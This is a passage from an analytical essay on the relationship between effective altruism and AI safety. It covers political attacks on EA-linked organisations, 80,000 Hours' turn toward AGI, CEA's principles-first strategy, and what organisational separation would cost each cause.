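Nearly all the organisations in the Review's investigation, including METR, Redwood, Guidelight and Encode, already had names that did not mention effective altruism, but opponents still found their connections to it. They did the same with Anthropic, whose leaders had publicly rejected the label.

The same thing had happened to the Horizon Institute, which places fellows with AI expertise in government offices. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked it to the movement through its funding and two leaders' previous jobs at a Georgetown think tank. Humans First, an advocacy group aimed at Trump's supporters that talks to voters about jobs and surveillance, faced similar scrutiny in May 2026, when the Examiner ran an article about its origins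 headlined "From effective altruists to MAGA."

A different name can still help with people who don't investigate. Because so few Americans had heard of effective altruism, Trump's officials could define it for them. The slogan "Americanism, not AI safety" would have worked much less well, since most people want AI to be safe. Effective altruists were also easy to caricature. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, about 70% leaned left, 69% were men, 75% were white, and their average age was 32.

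Separate infrastructure might have helped more than a separate name. The memo could bring up shrimp and veganism because effective altruists consider every possible cause, and they discuss these subjects at the same conferences and on the same Forum as AI. A field that had only ever worked on AI would have given the memo less material. But separating now would be too late to protect the current generation of researchers. Even if AI safety had separated completely in 2023, an opponent could still find that Barnes founded a student society in 2015.

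The attackers' main motive would also have remained. Trump wants fast AI development because he fears losing to China, and a slowdown might hurt the stock market. He could call the danger a hoax without mentioning effective altruism, and Sankar compared AI safety itself to Marxism. Without the effective altruism label, opponents of the people who worried about AI would probably have called them "doomers", as many already did.

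Effective altruism might have gained more from an earlier separation than AI safety would have. Singer thinks the administration turned on effective altruism because of the movement's concern about AI, and charities that hand out bed nets gained nothing from being drawn into that quarrel. This fits MacAskill's original proposal, which was meant to protect effective altruism.

### Allies and open ties

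A more promising defence is to have supporters who are clearly not effective altruists. *Pacing the Frontier* partly achieves this, because its signatories work for the companies that a slowdown would restrain, and many presumably own shares in them. The Review traced the organisations that helped with the letter but not the people who signed it, so it did not show how many of them were effective altruists. The number could be substantial, since many effective altruists joined these companies because they were worried about AI.

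Politicians and campaigners are better evidence of broad support. In September Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Washington conference to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders called for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon called for a slower pace and for cutting China off from American AI. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviews Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement, and his wife Randan. They are recruiting Republicans, parents and religious leaders to the cause.

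Opponents can reply that effective altruists have manipulated such people, as the Review implies they manipulated the public. That reply makes the theory almost impossible to disprove, because it treats supporters inside the movement as conspirators and those outside it as dupes. It also becomes less convincing with each new ally who has independent reasons for concern. Bannon, for example, worries about jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies.

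New allies do not change who funds the older organisations, so the older organisations still have to decide how much to disclose. An investigation into a group's backers does more damage when readers think the group hid them. BlueDot and MATS have sensible reasons not to mention effective altruism to applicants, most of whom want to learn about AI. But an organisation can leave the label off its recruitment page and still list its donors publicly, and a person can say "I'm not an effective altruist, though many of my colleagues are."

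If a group publishes a list of its donors, a congressman's assistant who sees Coefficient's name on it may cancel a meeting, and hostile reporters will have less digging to do. But if the group advises the government or investigates AI companies, the names will probably come out anyway. Academic journals commonly require authors to declare their funding and conflicts of interest, and AI evaluators could do the same in every report, along with relevant past jobs. Critics could still argue that the evaluators were biased, but they could no longer claim to have uncovered hidden ties.

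## How organisations have divided, and what division costs

Since 2023 the main organisations in effective altruism have made different decisions about how much of their work should be about AI. 80,000 Hours, the careers service, turned almost entirely to AI but kept its ties to the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept every cause and gave AI the most attention. Some local groups changed their names. None of these choices is a complete separation from the movement, so most claims about the downsides of one are still guesswork.

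### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while also advising on many others. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of the organisation's staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that people could still influence it before laws and norms settled. 80,000 Hours also didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well and keep up with everything else.

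The effect on each of 80,000 Hours' programmes depended on how much time other causes took. The job board still lists global health jobs, though they must meet a higher standard, because listing them hardly slows the search for AI jobs. Writing about global health takes a writer away from AI, so 80,000 Hours told readers to expect no new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI, though it kept the old ones online. It counts many subjects as related to AGI, including how AI could make a pandemic more likely.

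80,000 Hours admitted that this would leave other causes more neglected. It hoped someone would start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and it named Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good as services that already covered some of those causes. A commenter on Reardon's 2026 post about reviving the movement now sends people with general questions to Probably Good instead of 80,000 Hours.

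Some readers asked what would make 80,000 Hours change its mind. A Forum user, untanglerfish, suggested that it publicly promise to return to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a chosen test by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but gave no figures or dates. In the first announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) called AGI by 2030 plausible. In early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It was reasonable to keep the strategy, since a delay of a few years hardly weakens the case for working on AI. But an organisation can keep making small revisions like this for a long time, which is a good reason to set a threshold in advance.

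Another reader feared that if AI stalled, 80,000 Hours would lose the trust it had earned as an adviser on many causes, and suggested a separate organisation for the AI work. 80,000 Hours accepted the risk in its reply but said that staying broad was risky too, because it would fail to reach people who cared only about AI and would mislead readers about what its staff believed. Partway through 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that people had already spent more than twice as many hours on its material that year as in all of 2024. Most of the increase came from videos, so the growth may be due more to the format than to the focus on AI.

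In April 2025, 80,000 Hours also left Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed both it and CEA. It had announced that plan in 2023, so the two changes are largely unrelated. Personal ties remained after the legal separation. CEA's chief operating officer sat on both of the new boards 80,000 Hours announced, and one board also had members from Open Philanthropy and Britain's AI Security Institute.

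### Koehler's case for teaching the principles

Later that year Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, wrote a memo arguing that her team should keep teaching effective altruism's ideas and sending readers to the movement, because these ideas would help with AI. The memo gives her own view, though it influences what her team does.

Nobody has a reliable method for making AGI go well. Koehler compares the effort to a start-up still trying out products, rather than a factory that only needs more workers. The work therefore needs people who can change direction without waiting for instructions. She also expects AI to raise moral questions that common sense can't answer, such as whether AI systems should have rights. People who work on AI also face unusual temptations from money, power and fashion, and a community that talks openly about right and wrong can reward those who resist.

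Koehler thinks effective altruism does these things imperfectly but better than the alternatives. Rationalists are more interested in thinking clearly than in doing good. People who work in AI safety without ties to either community tend to be professionals with a concrete job to do, and seldom go back to first principles. She would consider a new moral movement devoted to AI, but fears it would take too long to build and probably fail.

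One critic replied that effective altruism had already failed Koehler's test, because in practice it trained people to work for AI companies, Anthropic above all, and no longer questioned whether they should. Another commenter estimated that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of most trust and safety teams at the leading companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects. These are impressions, and both could be true, since a movement can staff the unglamorous projects and still treat a job at Anthropic as the main goal.

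One person who read the memo argued that AI safety's need for effective altruism may change over time. A few years ago, only people who were willing to look odd took AI risk seriously, and effective altruism supplied many of them. Now people can take it seriously without looking odd. But if AI soon forces choices about what kind of future to build, the field may need moral philosophers again. Someone who judges effective altruism by what AI safety needs in 2026 could therefore cut the connection shortly before the field needs it again.

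### The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps every cause

CEA might have narrowed its focus to AI, as 80,000 Hours did. In *Three journeys for effective altruism*, Robinson (2024) wrote that the committee that chose him as chief executive had been open to someone who would focus only on AI. He instead committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach, which leaves people to choose their own cause.

Zach Robinson's own career is part of his case. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, and failed. Robinson thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged men in the technology industry. He took a job at Open Philanthropy, working on global health and farm animals, and changed his mind about AI safety only after many hours of conversation with colleagues who shared his values. It mattered to him that the people he disagreed with were often vegans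 who gave a tenth of their income to the poor.

An AI safety group would probably never have recruited him, and there may be others like him. He also cites a survey in which 73% of respondents said that effective altruism's ideas drew them in more than any one cause did. But the survey covered only people who had joined the movement, so it left out anyone who would have joined an AI safety group but found a general movement off-putting.

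An organisation can keep every cause and still give some more attention than others. At the EA Global conferences of 2023, about 43% of the content on the main stages was about existential risk, 14% about global health and development, and 10% about animal welfare. The remaining third concerned no particular cause. AI's share was somewhat smaller than existential risk's, which also includes pandemics and nuclear war. Robinson expected AI to remain the most prominent cause, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

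He also described how the balance could tip further without anyone intending it. CEA gives some weight to the opinions of the movement's leaders, whom it surveys at a private meeting. If those leaders favour existential risk, CEA may invite more people who work on it to the next meeting, and the people surveyed there will favour it even more strongly. A commenter added that funders have a similar influence, and argued that nobody should judge organisers of general groups by the causes their members choose. A funder who wants recruits for AI safety can pay for groups that are openly about AI safety.

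CEA has meanwhile been growing. It reports that attendance at EA Global rose 28%, from 2,294 people in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025, and that attendance at its smaller regional conferences rose 13%. *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026), a progress report by Robinson and his chief of staff, adds that CEA revived several student groups, including Stanford's, and that its underlying spending rose only 0.4%.

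The Effective Altruism Forum, where people argue about which problems matter most, did not share in this growth. The number of people who logged in rose by 1%, and the number of regular readers who also wrote something fell slightly, from 1,809 to 1,798. CEA had cut the staff working on the Forum from about five full-time equivalents to about two in 2025, and to a little over 1.5 in 2026. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Sarah (2026), who ran the Forum until she left for 80,000 Hours, thought CEA had put recruitment ahead of working out how to do the most good. That would make sense if the work on that question were going well, but she wasn't convinced that it was.

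An organisation can therefore keep every cause in its mission and still let debate about how those causes compare decline. The Forum's figures show that CEA's growth is weak evidence of a thriving debate, but they don't prove that the debate has declined, because a few excellent arguments matter more than a large number of comments.

### Conferences and local groups

CEA has tried something close to a separate AI safety conference. In 2024 it devoted its San Francisco Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because its funder wanted this and partly because people who worked on those risks had always made up much of its audience. The following year's conference had no theme. CEA also runs the Summit on Existential Security for a narrower, invited audience. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety* described the summit as separate from EA Global and much smaller.

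AI safety has its own meetings, but people still travel to EA Global to discuss AI. At the London conference in May 2026, a team from MIT FutureTech (2026), a university research group, met staff from Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, Rethink Priorities and the World Bank. The team would have been less likely to meet World Bank staff at a purely technical conference.

Some local groups have taken neutral names or become AI safety groups, though it is unclear how many. In a survey of the movement's leaders, respondents mostly agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate groups for effective altruism and AI safety. Other groups have kept the effective altruism name and done well. EA Netherlands, a national organisation with two staff, saw its conference attendance rise from 380 to 517 in 2025. At the conference, 57 attendees pledged to give part of their income to charity,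 a record for a regional conference.

A group with a neutral name may run the same programme as before, or it may have stopped comparing causes. Newcomers can't tell which from the name, so a group that has settled on AI would help them by putting AI in its name.

### Three ways to divide the work

These changes point towards three possible arrangements. AI safety could split off completely, with its own donors and events. It could have separate organisations but share donors and conferences with effective altruism. Or it could remain part of effective altruism, as the movement's largest cause. The three arrangements differ most in who does four jobs that a movement needs.

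| | Full split | Separate bodies, shared donors and events | One movement, AI the largest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running events | AI safety runs its own, and EA Global covers other causes | CEA runs mixed conferences, and AI groups add specialist ones | CEA runs nearly all of them |
| Giving careers advice | Separate services with no duty to refer people to each other | 80,000 Hours for AI, Probably Good and others for the rest | One service for every cause |
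| Comparing causes | Effective altruists only | Effective altruists, and donors who fund several causes | Everyone, including people in AI safety |
| Handling complaints about conduct | Employers, universities or a new body | CEA at its own events, with gaps elsewhere | CEA's community health team |

In practice the movement falls between the arrangements in the last two columns. 80,000 Hours acts like a separate body, while CEA acts as though there were one movement. MacAskill's later plan for effective altruists to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI would bring the movement closer to the last column.

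People debating separation seldom discuss how to handle complaints about someone's behaviour, which matters in a field where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or lovers. CEA's community health team deals with personal and community problems across all causes. Suppose it received several complaints about a researcher and barred him from EA Global. If AI safety groups ran their own retreats and had no way to learn of the complaints, he could still attend those. A complete split would at least make it clear that AI safety needed its own team, whereas with shared events everybody may assume that CEA is handling complaints.

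A full split would most harm the work of comparing causes. In a 2019 survey, 42% of effective altruists said they had changed their main cause since joining. In a separate AI safety field, nobody would have the job of asking whether another problem now deserved the next recruit or the next million dollars, so that job would fall to donors who fund several causes.

AI safety advocates would also lose some useful contacts. Robinson reports that they have asked experienced animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on getting companies to adopt voluntary rules. He doubts that the two groups would have worked together without effective altruism. They could have contacted each other without it, but people are more likely to ask a favour of someone they have met.

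### Influence without purpose

Reardon argued in 2025 that AI safety might succeed as a separate field but abandon its original purpose. He worries that people who need broad alliances will play down their real aims to gain influence, planning to use it later to reduce extinction risk, but will no longer want to once they have it. He compares them to a young idealist who enters politics and keeps compromising until he votes for things he had wanted to stop.

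Reardon illustrates this with a retreat, which he says he fictionalised, held by a local group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four of the roughly 25 attendees were vegetarian or vegan, whereas before 2023 he would have expected about 70%. A talk on earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) left most of them unmoved and mildly offended a few. Because the retreat is fictionalised, these numbers illustrate his worry but are not evidence for it. Diet is also a poor test of whether someone still cares about preventing extinction.

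His criticism of BlueDot's AI safety course is more specific. The curriculum's most accessible summary of AI's risks covered discrimination, copyright, the exploitation of workers, privacy, loneliness and faulty self-driving cars before it reached what he calls "real risks". Several times he met graduates of the course who seemed not to know that anyone worried about extinction.

A course can sensibly begin with harms that newcomers already recognise, and the order of topics in one reading is weak evidence about the rest. Reardon's account of the graduates is more troubling, because anyone who finishes a course on AI safety should be able to explain the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, even if they reject it. Reardon's handful of conversations can't establish how common the problem is, but BlueDot could find out by asking a random sample of graduates to explain the argument.

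Koehler replied to Reardon's essay that people and organisations have always had to aim at intermediate goals rather than at the good itself. A malaria charity counts bed nets because it can't directly measure the good it does, and 80,000 Hours now aims at a safe transition to AGI in the same way. This is a fair answer as long as someone keeps checking that the nets still save lives. Reardon complains that fewer people in AI safety are checking whether their own intermediate goals still lead to good.

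Another reader tried to describe how the drift would happen, while admitting to some caricature, and listed three forms:

- People keep their original aim but never stop gathering influence. There is always another contact to make, and they can never be sure that dangerous AI is close enough to justify spending what they have gathered.
- Their values change a little at a time. The reader borrows a thought experiment in which Gandhi takes a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill, and so minds the next pill less. An organisation can change in the same way if it hires outsiders for their connections and the staff who care most about extinction then leave.
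- They go on seeking status, as people do, but from a different audience. Among effective altruists, someone can win respect by working on extinction risk. In Washington or at an AI company, people may be more impressed by a popular product or a position on the issue of the month.

The reader guessed that the search for status was the most common of the three. Reardon thought the three probably reinforced one another. Neither concluded that AI safety should stay small.

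Each form would leave different evidence. If an organisation only gathers influence, its budget and access to officials will grow while it passes up chances to use them. For example, it might stay silent on a risk-reducing bill because the sponsor is unpopular. Changing values should show up in a yearly anonymous staff survey, particularly if newer employees rank extinction risk much lower than the founders do. To detect status-seeking, someone could ask staff in confidence which of their projects matter most and compare the answers with the projects their organisation promotes.

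Even clear signs of change wouldn't prove that leaving effective altruism was the cause. An organisation might shift its focus from extinction to unemployment because its staff had learnt something. A fair test would compare groups that dropped the movement's name and ideas with similar groups that kept them. Embracing the movement doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since Sam Bankman-Fried proclaimed its principles more loudly than almost anyone and still committed fraud.

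### Whether a field needs a shared moral theory

Most fields manage without a shared moral philosophy. Aircraft engineers can be Catholics or utilitarians, and they seldom need to discuss it because they all want aeroplanes to be safe. Doctors disagree about abortion and assisted dying but work together on vaccines. Much of AI safety is similar. A researcher who wants to stop models from deceiving their users doesn't need a view on the moral importance of people who will live in a million years.

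The comparison breaks down where people disagree about what safety is for. Engineers can recognise a crash, but it is less obvious whether a future in which AI systems run everything and treat people kindly would count as a success, or whether it would be good for the United States to reach AGI first. Koehler's argument is strongest here. Most of the people who carry out the work can avoid such questions, but not those who choose a laboratory's research goals or decide which organisations get grants.

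In the same survey in which they favoured separate student groups, the movement's leaders mostly agreed that AI safety should include many more people from outside effective altruism, as global health and animal welfare do. But they reached no consensus on whether to make some of the movement's principles a core part of the field. A workable compromise would be to teach the principles to people who set priorities and let everyone else focus on doing their jobs well. This would give the priority-setters a good deal of power, so they should explain their reasoning to colleagues who don't share their philosophy.

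### What the other causes stand to lose

Effective altruism would lose many of its most committed people in a full split. In one survey of effective altruists, 64% prioritised causes concerning the long-term future and 47% prioritised causes with nearer-term benefits, and the gap was wider among the most engaged. If people working on AI left, EA Global would lose many of its speakers and probably some of its funding. CEA would also find it harder to hire. It tried to expand its communications team from one person to seven in 2025 but ended the year with three, partly because so many organisations were competing for the few people with both the skills and the background.

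If AI dominates the movement instead, people who work on other causes may leave, as some global health specialists hinted in 2023. One commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* wanted someone to check whether these specialists were attending fewer conferences or were less likely to return. CEA's attendance figures for 2025 aren't broken down by cause, so attendance among people who work on global health could have fallen even though the total rose 28%. CEA could answer most of the question by publishing how many people from each cause attended each year and how many came back.

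The best evidence so far comes from an exchange under Reardon's 2026 post. A commenter who works outside AI wrote that people in that position got less from the movement, professionally and socially, than in 2022. The commenter said that conversations at EA Global were increasingly with people who could seldom help and sometimes looked down on work outside AI. The commenter gave the example of Forethought, which once paid for doctoral students from many subjects to spend a month in Oxford studying how best to use scarce resources. It now concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI, and its own staff do most of the research.

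The commenter also wrongly claimed that funding for other causes had dried up. Another reader pointed out that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had moved $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024. Probably Good's job board had listed 148 jobs in four days, only ten of them explicitly in AI safety. CEA's figures support this reply. Its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the three previous years combined, and 8% of attendees at EA Global in New York made a full or trial giving pledge.

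The commenter admitted exaggerating but maintained that small grants and fellowships had become harder to find. Both may be right, since GiveWell can receive a billion dollars without making it easier for an economist to get a summer's funding. More money for malaria nets also gives malaria researchers no particular reason to attend an effective altruism conference.

This problem can arise even when everyone accepts the case for AI. The commenter thought that many effective altruists in other fields agreed that AI was the most important issue of the time. But they had doctorates, colleagues and jobs in those fields, often because they had followed the movement's advice ten years earlier, and they weren't going to start again. A malaria specialist who can attend two conferences a year may leave the movement without any quarrel, because they will learn more about their field at a global health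 conference than at an effective altruism one.

So the commenter suggested that effective altruism stop trying to be a professional network for everyone. It might instead become more like a liberal church, which people attend to renew their sense of purpose, or a debating society, whose members enjoy each other's company because they like the same kind of argument. Reardon liked both ideas, and one of the first events he devised for his new project combines a reading with a sermon or a debate. He thinks specialists never had much professional reason to keep coming, but they could still use the meetings to keep up with the world's problems and help newcomers choose one to work on.

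A movement like this could keep its malaria researchers, because it wouldn't have to compete with their professional conferences. But it would be harder to fund. CEA judges its success in recruiting talented people largely by their careers, and a researcher who attends a debate and then returns to the same job adds nothing by that measure, however much the debate improves her thinking. Sarah expects CEA's strategy from 2027 to pay more attention to how people work out what does the most good. If so, CEA will need a way to tell whether people are getting better at it.
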